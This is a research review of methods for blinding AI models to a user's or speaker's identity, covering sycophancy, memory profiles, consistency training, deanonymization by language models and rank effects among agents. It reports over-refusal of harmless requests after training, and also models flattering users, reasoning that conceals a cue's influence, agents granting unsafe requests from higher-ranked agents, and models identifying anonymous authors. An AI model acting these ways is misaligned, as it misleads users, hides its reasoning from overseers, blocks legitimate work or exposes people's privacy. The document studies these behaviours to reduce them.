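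Even with such a reliable label, the teams did worse than they would have by copying the expert every time (last column). In a task of ranking survival equipment for a crash on the Moon, the teams' error scores averaged about 25 whether or not the expert was named, compared with 15 for the expert alone. In the transcripts, the other members proposed compromises between the expert's ranking and their own. When all four members had the expert's information, they scored about as well as a single expert, so discussion alone does not explain the teams' higher errors.

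Several other studies have found that weaker members can make a debate less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy could fall during a debate even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a team that combined Qwen and Llama scored 33.7% on a set of hard arithmetic problems, while an all-Qwen team scored 58.8%. Members also differ in how well they resist a mistaken group. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini corrected a wrong consensus in 34.4% and 30.0% of cases, while a smaller Gemini model did so in 3.6%.

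Del Giudice and colleagues propose hiding model names from agents but telling them about each other's relevant abilities, while the software that runs the system records each agent's identity. This would remove the labels that split their groups into factions and could keep the information that helped Pappu's teams. They have not tested whether descriptions of ability would also create factions. The system would also have to estimate each agent's ability on a new question without an answer key.

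## Can a model disregard who the user is?

Software can delete names from a debate between agents, but a chatbot usually has to work with some information about its user. It may have notes from months of conversation, and the wording of a message often shows which opinions and interests are the user's. Developers and researchers have therefore tried to get models to answer as if they didn't have this information.

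### How much memory adds

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how knowing about a real user affects a model's advice. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no information about the student, with the student's past conversations, or with a memory profile built from them.

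A response counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the rate without any information and the estimated change, in percentage points, from adding each kind:

| Model | No information | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
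| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The conflicts were not the students' own, so a profile was unlikely to contain facts that excused the user's behaviour. The profile also held less information than the conversations it came from, yet it had a much larger effect on three of the models, possibly because it came with an instruction to personalise the response. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information itself. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. Adding unrelated conversations generated by another model raised Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9.

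Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of a user's profile from that of conversation history more cleanly. A matching profile alone raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, while a long conversation with an invented user, without a profile, raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points. The conversation raised agreement even when it belonged to a different user from the one asking the question. An equally long series of maths, science and coding questions lowered agreement by 1.5 points, so length alone did not cause the increase.

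When the model had already read a long conversation with the same user, adding the profile raised agreement by only another 1.8 points. The conversation may have made the profile partly redundant, or pushed it too far from the question to have its full effect. Either way, deleting the profile but keeping the conversation will remove only part of the increase in agreement.

### Sixty disputes with the sides swapped

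Christian and Mazor tested whether models can disregard a more basic fact, which side of an argument is the user's. They used 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, loans, inheritances and child custody. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts, based on the same facts. The researchers swapped only the labels and the order of the accounts, which made 240 prompts. The model had to answer "You" or "Them".

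The researchers converted the probability each model gave each answer into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. An increase of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Making a party the user rather than the user's opponent raised the log-odds that the model would side with that party by an average of 16.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.3 in GPT-4.1.

These shifts are very large. Suppose a model would be evenly split on a dispute if it didn't know which party was the user, and learning this moves it by half the total shift. Qwen would then favour the user by odds of about 3,000 to 1, and GPT-4.1 by about 107 to 1. In practice the models often favour one side because of the content, so these odds don't show how many verdicts would change. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

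Instructions did not remove the bias. The researchers tried telling the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore that one of the parties was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know which party was the user. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 under all three instructions. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user when told to ignore the user's identity or imagine not knowing it, though by less than before (2.5 to 6.6). When told not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user by 5.9. By the same calculation as above, it would side with the opponent in an evenly balanced dispute by odds of about 20 to 1.

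A model given such an instruction must correct for a bias without knowing how large it is, so it may correct too little or too much. Christian and Mazor found the same difficulty in a second experiment, which used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the models' answers with those the models gave when the text did not mention race or gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blinded ones by an average of 3.9 on the log-odds scale. When they asked it what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, the average difference grew to 9.2.

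Adding a redacted version of the case to the same conversation stopped the models from favouring any race or gender by a statistically significant amount, but GPT-4.1's answers still differed by an average of 7.3 from those it gave when truly blinded. A method can therefore treat groups more equally on average while making individual decisions less like those of a blinded judge.

### Asking a fresh copy

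A language model can blind itself to a fact by questioning a fresh copy of itself that never learned it, which people can't do. Christian and Mazor gave Qwen and GPT-4.1 a tool for this. Both used it poorly in the disputes. Qwen almost never questioned its copy. GPT-4.1 did so in roughly 20 to 70% of cases, depending on the instruction, but often left out information that the copy needed.

The researchers therefore did the blinding themselves, replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". They then showed each model its copy's answer as though the model had asked for it. This tests whether a model will accept a properly blinded answer, but not whether it can obtain one by itself.

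GPT-4.1 followed its copy 79% of the time overall, 83% when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it sided with the opponent. For Qwen, the paper reports 94% and 89%, but an overall rate of 85%. An average can't be lower than both of its parts, so at least one of Qwen's figures must be wrong or refer to a different set of cases.

GPT-4.1's figures imply that little bias towards the user remained. If its copy sided with the user in 50 of 100 disputes, GPT-4.1 would follow the copy in about 41 or 42 of those and overrule it in the user's favour in another 12, siding with the user in 53 or 54 overall. The bias was still statistically significant under every instruction, but far smaller than with instructions alone.

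Christian and Mazor interpret the selective overruling as evidence that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they had an unbiased answer and rejected it in the user's favour. The evidence for this is limited. GPT-4.1 also overruled its copy 17% of the time when the copy agreed with the user, so much of its overruling did not favour the user. It could also still see which side was the user's when it gave its final answer, so the bias that the instructions failed to remove could have made its overruling selective without any deliberate choice to flatter.

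Software could avoid the problem by returning the copy's answer directly. Christian and Mazor suggest a related method, in which the model edits the conversation to remove the user's identity and then continues from the edited version. Either method would stop the model from overruling a blinded answer, but also from correcting a copy that lacked something important. Because the disputes have no right answers, the experiment can't show how often the model was right to overrule the copy.

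Both models are old (Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025), and newer models may favour the user less to begin with. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT 5.1 was the only model that showed no significant change with either past conversations or a profile.

### Changing the question

Newer models still have trouble with instructions to disregard the user. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, gave six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. They followed each question with a remark suggesting that the answer was yes or a matching one suggesting that it was no, without any evidence. Their measure is

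*S* = log₁₀ [*P*(yes | the remark suggests yes) / *P*(yes | the remark suggests no)]

An *S* of 0 means the remark made no difference, and an *S* of 1 means the model said yes ten times as often when the remark favored yes. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced *S* in some but raised it in Llama 4 Scout. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes overcorrected, disagreeing with the remark more than they would have without the instruction.

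Bhalla and Gligorić got better results by showing the models ten worked examples of a five-step procedure: identify what the user's remark suggests, consider what the answer would be if it had suggested the opposite, reason from general knowledge, ignore the remark, and decide. When the remarks expressed certainty, *S* fell from 1.40 to 0.02 in Claude Opus 4.6. But the procedure pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further towards contradicting the user, and Gemma 3 4B still followed confident remarks to some extent.

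The improvement may not come entirely from considering the opposite remark. The models had to answer in one word when given the simple instruction, but could work through several steps in the new procedure. A fairer comparison would also let them reason freely after the simple instruction.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried removing the user's opinion from the message. They took 40 debatable questions and rewrote each as statements of varying confidence. For example, "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" became "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta", and other versions said that the user believed this or was convinced of it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in response to the questions and much more in response to the statements. Sycophancy increased further when the user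 expressed a belief or conviction.

The researchers then tested ways of undoing this. In the two-step version, one model turned the statement into a question and passed only the question to a second model. In the one-step version, a single model rewrote the statement and then answered, with the original still in view. Compared with an ordinary prompt, the study's estimates imply that the methods lowered the odds of a higher sycophancy score by these factors:

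| Method | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 1.9 times |
| Rewriting as a question, one step | 2.6 times |
| Rewriting as a question, two steps | 5.4 times |

The two-step method is a form of blinding, because the answering model never sees what the user believes. Its advantage over the one-step method fits Christian and Mazor's finding that models do better when the information is absent than when they try to ignore it. In a separate test, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. The new wording still made it clear that the person asking held the opinion.

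Part of the large gap between questions and statements may come from how the researchers measured it. Two models graded each response for faults such as excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement, which can hardly occur when the user has not taken a position. The questions also had no clear answers, so a lower score does not mean the response was more accurate.

### Training a model to answer consistently

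Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a question with a misleading cue as it would have responded without the cue. The model first answers the plain question. The developer then adds a cue, such as a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong answer, and trains the model to produce its original response anyway. If *y* is that response and *x*′ is the question with the cue, training minimises

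−log π(*y* | *x*′)

where π is the probability that the model gives that response. Nobody has to write an ideal answer or label the correct one, because the model supplies its own target.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared this method with one that acts on a model's activations. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained the second set of models to have similar activations with and without the cue, over the part of the prompt that both versions shared. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested:

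| Model | Before training | Trained on responses | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Training each model on its own responses changed its accuracy on the plain questions by less than two points. When the researchers instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

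The gains still fell well short of complete consistency. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers copied the activations from the plain question into the model as it read the version with the cue, and it then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time. A model unaffected by the cue would do about as well, since Gemma got 39% of the plain questions wrong and would pick the user's particular wrong answer about a third of those times by chance. Training closed only 35 to 40% of the gap between the original model and this 86% level.

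A model can also learn to ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues used the same method to make models refuse dangerous requests hidden inside role-play or other distracting text. In tests, training Gemini on responses cut the share of these requests that it carried out from 67.8% to 2.9%, but also cut the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that it answered from 98.1% to 73.1%. Training on activations caused fewer refusals of harmless requests but was also much less effective against dangerous ones. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the problem.

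When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, developers can read that reasoning for signs that something irrelevant has influenced the answer. But training a model to reproduce its entire original response also trains it not to mention the cue, since the original response was written without one. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that this could hide a cue's influence without removing it. When a cue still changed the answer, the trained models mentioned it less often than before training.

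Their alternative, rate matching, constrains only the final answer. Suppose a model picks a particular wrong answer 5% of the time without a cue and 40% of the time when a cue favours it. The researchers sample many responses to both versions and give each response to the second one a reward of

−(*p* − *p*₀)(*T* − *p*)

where *p* is 0.40, *p*₀ is 0.05, and *T* is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. A response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that resists it gets 0.14, so training moves the rate towards 5%. Mentioning the cue has no direct effect on the reward.

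Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with ordinary consistency training on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. They trained the models on one kind of cue and tested them on that kind and five others. On the new cues, rate matching reduced Llama's bias as much as ordinary training did. It also reduced GPT OSS's bias, while ordinary training had no clear effect on it. Rate matching mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention the cue, except that GPT OSS less often mentioned the kind it was trained on.

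The cue used in training was a misleading argument, not a statement of who the user was, so these results are only indirect evidence about blinding. A model should be able to consider an argument while ignoring who made it, but training that discourages it from responding to arguments could also make it ignore arguments it should consider.

### Reducing the sense of an audience

Sycophancy might depend on having someone to please, whoever that person is. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *No Matter Who You Are*, using versions of Gemma and Llama from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They call the quality of being directed at someone "addressivity". To find it inside a model, they compared the model's activations when the input signalled that it was replying to a person with its activations when the input did not. In one comparison,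 they told the model either to respond to a user or to continue a text.

They then steered the models by adding or subtracting this direction at every position in the text, much as Kumar and Chopra removed the directions for sources and users. Steering consistently affected sycophancy in the assistants but not in the earlier versions, even though both could identify who was being addressed. Assistant training therefore seems to strengthen the link between recognising an audience and trying to please it.

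Steering reduced flattery more than it reduced the models' tendency to abandon right answers when users objected. In Llama, the most effective direction cut a score for validating the user in moral conflicts from 0.50 to 0.25. But Llama still abandoned right answers 67.0% of the time, down from 72.1%, and Gemma did so 73.5% of the time, down from 75.5%.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether sycophancy depends on a particular addressee by training Gemma models to address "John" instead of the usual "user". If it did, they expected the models to flatter John most, but the models were about as sycophantic towards five other names that had not appeared in that role during training. The larger model abandoned 55% of its right answers when John objected and an average of 54% when the others did.

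Hiding a user's name would therefore do little good if the model still had evidence of what the user wanted to hear. But the names revealed nothing about expertise, so the experiment doesn't contradict the finding that some models defer much more to physicians than to students. It also doesn't mean that blinding requires removing the audience. Christian and Mazor's blinded copies still answered someone, but had no information about which side that person was on.

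### Cost, and what each method gives up

These studies used different models and measures, so their results do not provide a ranking of the methods. The practical differences are clearer:

| Method | Cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the memory profile | Almost none | Relevant facts in the profile |
| Asking a fresh copy | Redaction and at least one extra model call | Anything about the user that the redaction removes |
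| Rewriting a claim as a question | A rewriting step, with a second model for the strongest effect | What the user believes and how firmly |
| Considering the opposite remark | Ten worked examples in the prompt and a longer answer | Possibly some willingness to agree, as in Claude Haiku |
| Consistency training | Training, but nothing extra per answer | Possibly useful suggestions from users, and mentions of the cue |
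| Rate matching | 16,384 sampled responses for 64 training questions | Possibly useful suggestions from users |
| Steering | Access to the model's activations | Some accuracy (the researchers allowed a loss of up to 5%) |

There is little evidence on what a model loses by disregarding who the user is. Christian and Mazor's disputes and the UK institute's questions have no answer key, and the tests of consistency training, like most tests of source labels, used only wrong suggestions. Bhalla and Gligorić found that their procedure left Claude Sonnet 4.6 responsive to explicit evidence for or against a claim, but they checked only that model. A developer could measure the loss from consistency training by including correct suggestions in the test and comparing harmful with helpful revisions, as Tang and Lin did for expert labels.

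Developers also need to decide which facts about the user are irrelevant. A person who asks whether a marathon training plan is sensible may have a heart condition and may also have written the plan. The model needs to know about the heart condition, but its assessment should not depend on who wrote the plan. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems summarise profiles differently or leave them out when a task calls for factual correction. Passing on only the medical fact would be more precise, but the software would have to work out which fact was relevant before the model answered.

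## Can a speaker's identity be hidden at all?

Deleting an author's name and title may not hide their identity, because the topic, the references, the writing style or a stray "my" in an account of a dispute can reveal it. Another part of the system can also pass the author's identity to the judge.

### How often reviewers guess the author

Most reviewers of an anonymous paper don't name its author correctly, but a paper has several reviewers, and often at least one does. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to name an author whenever they thought they could (*Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, 2017).

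| Conference | Reviews with a correct guess | Share of guesses that were right | Papers on which at least one reviewer guessed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE 2016 | 10% | 72% | 25% |
| OOPSLA 2016 | 26% | 85% | 50% |
| PLDI 2016 | 19% | 74% | 44% |

Guessing was optional, so some reviewers may have recognised an author without saying so. Blinding was less successful in earlier studies. A review of them, cited by Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020), found that it succeeded only 53 to 73% of the time.

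At ASE, the most common basis for a guess was the paper's topic (75 responses). Another 31 responses mentioned obvious references to the authors' earlier work, data or code, and 21 came from people who had already reviewed or read a draft. Although authors can't disguise a paper's topic, they can disguise their references. More careful editing would help, since 13% of the papers at PLDI accounted for 40% of the guesses there.

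Wrong guesses may matter too. PLDI accepted 22% of papers whose authors a reviewer had correctly guessed, 25% of papers with only wrong guesses, and 7% of papers with no guesses. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers who like a paper are more likely to attribute it to a researcher they know. But reviewers could also be kinder to a paper because they wrongly believe a famous colleague wrote it.

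### What preprints reveal

Many authors post a paper online under their own names before reviewers see the anonymous version. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) found that authors had done this with more than a third of the submissions to two 2021 conferences, ICML (machine learning) and EC (economics and computation). In an anonymous survey, 36% of responding reviewers at ICML and 42% at EC admitted searching online for a paper they had been assigned. The response rates were 16% and 51%, and reviewers who had searched may have been less willing to answer.

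Other reviewers had come across the papers by accident. When ICML asked reviewers about assigned papers that were already online, they said they had seen 8% of them outside the review process. EC asked its reviewers about papers that matched their interests but were not assigned to them, and they said they had seen 21%.

Preprints expose some authors more than others. ICML's reviewers had seen 10.9% of the posted papers from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7.2% of those from other institutions, and authors at highly ranked institutions were also more likely to post preprints. Bharadhwaj and colleagues examined about 5,000 submissions to ICLR in 2019 and 2020, when the conference hid authors' names. Well-known authors had higher acceptance rates for papers they had posted before or during review than for their other papers, while the opposite tended to be true for little-known authors.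 Preprints may have restored the advantage of a famous name, but well-known authors may also have posted their best work early.

Rastogi and colleagues recommend that conferences tell reviewers clearly whether they may search for a paper. They also suggest that authors submit their paper under a different title and reword the abstract.

### Language models that recognise authors

Software could identify many academic authors long before chatbots existed. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study that used automated methods to identify who wrote anonymous papers with 40 to 50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier papers.

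The newest language models can identify an author from a single text, without a web search or a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 reviews from ICML 2020, which the conference had never made public. It named the reviewer correctly 55% of the time. It also named a co-author of 46% of a sample of new papers on language processing, and the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

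These models recognise people whose writing they have probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, named the author of 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well, but of none of the 91 by writers it did not know. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes a similar limit. Claude Opus 4.7 identified Piper from 125 unpublished words, but it could not identify friends who had published little. For one friend, it named two other members of the same chat group, including Piper, presumably because friends pick up each other's writing habits.

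The topic of a text can reveal a lot about who wrote it. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave older open-weight models a paper's title and abstract and asked which of five researchers had written it. Qwen2.5-72B was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Graduate researchers were right 11% of the time, but this is a poor benchmark because it is below chance and comes from only 100 judgements. When the other four candidates worked in unrelated fields, the model shortlisted an average of 1.8 names and included the true author 84% of the time. With the most closely matched candidates, it shortlisted an average of 2.8 names and included the true author 51% of the time, no better than picking that many names at random.

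A guess at a speaker's profession or nationality may be enough to bias a judge who doesn't know the speaker's name. Models can build such a profile when they have plenty of text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise what users of the forum Hacker News had revealed about their careers, backgrounds and interests. They then removed direct identifiers and had an AI agent search the web to identify each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of 338 people and named the wrong person in 25 cases. All 338 had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. But a chatbot's memory of months of conversation could reveal just as much as a forum history.

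Evidence on whether models can infer traits from less text is mixed. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), models inferred writers' gender from their posts with 69% accuracy (against a baseline of 54%) and their ideology with 35% (against 31%), but did no better than the baseline on six other attributes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes this kind of inference as well established, but in its own small case study, six leading models misjudged a writer's age. If a label is removed, a model may therefore replace it with a wrong guess.

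### Style as an authority cue

A message can still read as though a doctor wrote it after "I am a doctor" is deleted. For example, a user who wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds might write "antibiotics get rid of a cold" or "antibiotic therapy resolves acute viral rhinitis", and might or might not claim to be a doctor. Comparing an AI system's responses to the four combinations would separate the effect of the claimed credential from the effect of formal or technical language.

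In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) tested open-weight models by varying the speaker's claimed credentials and register separately. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, in English and several regional varieties of Spanish and Portuguese. For some models, a sophisticated tone produced more deference than an explicit claim to expertise. Deference also differed significantly between regional varieties of the same language, so a fix that works in one variety may not work in another.

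Professional language is weak evidence of expertise. A layperson can imitate it, especially with an AI writing tool, and a doctor typing in a hurry may not use it. If software deletes credentials but leaves the professional language, a model may trust a fluent amateur over a hurried doctor, even though the doctor's credential would have been better evidence.

### Rewriting everything in one style

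A program could remove this cue by rewriting every message in the same style before the judge reads it. An ordinary paraphrase may not be enough, because it can preserve the author's style, as *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) points out. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) reviews the faults of older methods of disguising authors. Substituting synonyms often made the text less grammatical and coherent. Translating it into another language and back could change its meaning, and adjusting broad qualities such as formality could leave the author's writing habits intact.

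*I Am No One* (2026) presents a method that profiles the features of a writer's style and rewrites the text to mask them. The method kept more of the meaning than methods that add random noise, and it still worked against an adversary who knew how it operated. But changing the style cannot hide a distinctive subject. Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text with an AI model only partly protected its author, because clues in the content remained.

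Rewriting can also remove or change content that the judge needs. "ST elevation in leads V2 to V4" is a specific finding on a heart trace, which a model can compare with the proposed diagnosis. "The heart trace looks abnormal" is easier to read but gives the model almost nothing to check. If the rewriter changes "I'd lean towards a fracture" to "this is a fracture", a tentative opinion becomes a firm one. And if it tidies a student's muddled essay, the grader will be marking the rewriter's work.

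The usual tests of anonymity can miss this damage because they measure how often software still identifies the author. *I Am No One* warns that a rewrite can do well on such a test by losing content as well as by hiding style.

### Names in other parts of a system

Even a perfectly anonymous message may reach the judge alongside information that identifies its author. In an early run, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Code, a programming tool, a text written by the owner of the account they were using and asked who wrote it. The answer quoted the owner's email address. The researchers ran most of their tests through an interface that did not give the models personal account information.

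Dietrich tested a system in which three agents rate political statements and see model names in two places. A fact-checking model's findings carry its name, and the agents see one another's names in the second round, when they can revise their scores. Dietrich first hid the names only in the second round, then in both places. The table shows how far agents moved towards their peers on average, on scales from −2 to 2, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how much the results varied.

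| Agents | Names visible | Hidden in second round | Names visible (repeat) | Hidden everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude | 0.22 ± 0.19 | 0.23 ± 0.20 | 0.24 ± 0.20 | 0.21 ± 0.18 |
| Three Gemini | 0.41 ± 0.27 | 0.43 ± 0.27 | 0.47 ± 0.27 | 0.43 ± 0.27 |
| Three GPT | 0.64 ± 0.29 | 0.64 ± 0.32 | 0.65 ± 0.27 | 0.57 ± 0.24 |
| One of each | 0.35 ± 0.20 | 0.35 ± 0.24 | 0.39 ± 0.28 | 0.42 ± 0.25 |

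Hiding names in the second round changed the averages by less than 0.02. Hiding them everywhere changed the averages by 0.03 to 0.09, lowering them in the three uniform teams and raising them in the mixed one. These differences are small compared with the spread, and none is statistically significant. The two columns with visible names come from identical conditions, yet for the Gemini and mixed teams, the gap between those columns is larger than the effect of hiding names everywhere. The test used only 30 statements, with five runs of each, and Dietrich was testing their own system.

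Dietrich concludes that the effects of the two routes cancel out, so hiding names in only one place can make a biased system look unbiased. The data are too noisy to establish this, and no run hid only the fact-checker's name. Developers should still check every route, because a name left in one place could undo the blinding in another.

The agents' writing could also have identified them. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, removed the names from political analyses by four models and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which model had written each one. It was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 99.6% of the time after seeing 40 labelled examples. GPT-5.2, for instance, kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated". So hiding all the names may not have fully blinded the agents in the earlier test, though neither study shows that they recognised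 each other while scoring.

### What partial blinding can still achieve

Imperfect blinding can still reduce bias. Sun and colleagues found that the best-known authors' scores fell after ICLR began hiding names, even though the conference still allowed preprints. Suppose a famous name adds one point to a paper's score. If a fifth of blinded reviewers recognise the author and react as they would to a printed name, the average bonus falls to 0.2 points.

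The benefit is smaller if judges recognise famous authors more often than others, as language models seem to. If they recognise 60% of famous authors, the bonus falls only to 0.6 points. Authors they don't recognise can also lose out. If half the papers have famous authors and the judge recognises only famous ones, the chance that an unrecognised author is famous is 29% rather than 50%, so a judge that favours fame has some reason to mark the paper down.

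However, these tests show whether models can identify an author when asked. A model asked only to grade a paper may not try, and may not change its grade even if it recognises the author.

Blinding can also be nearly complete when only a narrow fact needs to be hidden. In an anonymous debate between copies of one model, an agent can't easily recognize its own answer by style, because all the copies write alike. In a dispute between flatmates, careful redaction can hide which of them is the user, even if the model could still guess their ages.

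### Testing for leakage

A developer can test for leakage by giving the blinded text to a second model and asking it to guess the hidden fact. The result needs to be compared with a baseline, such as always choosing the most common answer. One simple measure is

leakage = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

which is 0 if the text is no help and 1 if it always gives the answer away. Applied to the results above, it gives:

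| Hidden fact | Accuracy | Baseline | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's ideology, from posts | 35% | 31% | 0.06 |
| Which of five researchers wrote an abstract | 42% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Author's gender, from posts | 69% | 54% | 0.33 |
| Which of four models wrote an analysis | 70.4% | 25% | 0.61 |
| The same, after 40 labelled examples | 99.6% | 25% | 0.99 |

The guesser should be at least as capable as the judge and have the same information. In Dietrich's study of style, Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance without examples, so a developer who used it as the guesser would have wrongly concluded that the texts were anonymous. The guesser should also have as much time to reason as the judge. For Reddit users whom Claude Fable 5.2 described as only slightly familiar, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 8% to 38%.

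If the text still reveals something about the speaker, the developer can test whether this changes the judge's answers by writing the same claim in several styles, as Maraia and colleagues did. Including both right and wrong claims would show whether the style leads to more harmful revisions than helpful ones.

A developer who hides identity by rewriting messages should also test the rewriter on questions that have known answers and contain no clue to the speaker. If the AI answers the rewritten questions less accurately than the originals, the rewriting must be the cause, since there was no identity to hide.

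## Would blinding make agents harder to manipulate, and what would it cost?

An agent that believes a false claim of rank can pay an invoice or share a confidential file, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. Nobody may notice the agent's mistake until it is too late to undo. Hiding rank might therefore protect agents from manipulation as well as improve their judgement.

### Rank among agents

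In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of AI agents jobs of unequal rank, such as manager and employee or head chef and sous chef, and had them talk. In one experiment, an agent tried to change the other's mind about a subject such as health or finance. In another, it asked for something that models are supposed to refuse, though some requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. The table shows how often the attempts succeeded.

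| Model | Subordinate persuades superior | Superior persuades subordinate | Superior grants unsafe request | Subordinate grants unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

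Superiors did better than subordinates in every model, but most of their successes did not depend on rank. If a speaker of unknown rank did as well as a subordinate, hiding the superiors' rank would have prevented about 18% of their successful attempts at persuasion and about 29% of the cases where agents granted their unsafe requests. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reported the superiors' advantage as a sign that agents obey authority even when it means bending the rules.

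Even those figures are uncertain, because Vijjini and colleagues did not test agents without ranks. Swapping the roles changed the listener's rank as well as the speaker's, so an agent may have given in because it was playing an employee, and hiding the manager's title would not change that. They used GPT-5 to judge which attempts had succeeded, and its judgments matched those of human annotators only about four times in five. The paper also gives two different figures for how often Llama 3.1 70B granted superiors' unsafe requests (7.9% and 6.9%).

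The researchers also told the models not to show these effects. GPT-5's superiors then persuaded their subordinates 1.8% of the time, and its subordinates persuaded their superiors 1.6% of the time. The gap nearly closed because GPT-5 became hard for anyone to persuade. This helps when a request is unsafe, but an agent that no colleague can persuade will also reject good advice. The instruction had less effect on Llama 3.1 8B, whose superiors still succeeded 20.7% of the time and subordinates 15.8%.

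Rank had a much larger effect in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which passed clinical cases through a chain of five agents. The third agent's recommendation conflicted with the medical guidelines. In one version, the last two agents read in their prompt that the third was highly experienced, but also that authorities can be wrong. The chain was always wrong with this cue and made no errors without it. Blinding would have prevented all of these errors, but the third agent was wrong by design, so the test could not show how much the cue would help when that agent was right.

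Deleting explicit statements of rank may remove much of rank's influence on a model. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) concludes that models respond to explicit instructions about authority without the deeper social reasoning that makes human hierarchies so pervasive. But in Maraia and colleagues' work on tone, some models deferred more to a sophisticated style than to a stated credential, which suggests that deleting these statements would not be as effective for every model.

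### What blinding leaves in place

Blinding removes claims of status, such as a job title or a claim to speak for head office, but it does not protect against persuasive arguments, messages repeated many times or forged documents. In Hu and Qu's experiment, six unattributed lines giving the same wrong answer made models abandon two-thirds of their right answers.

Many ways of persuading people don't depend on the speaker's title either. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested classic principles of human influence in 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models and found that the principles raised compliance. Authority is only one of them, and others include returning favours and going along with what other people do.

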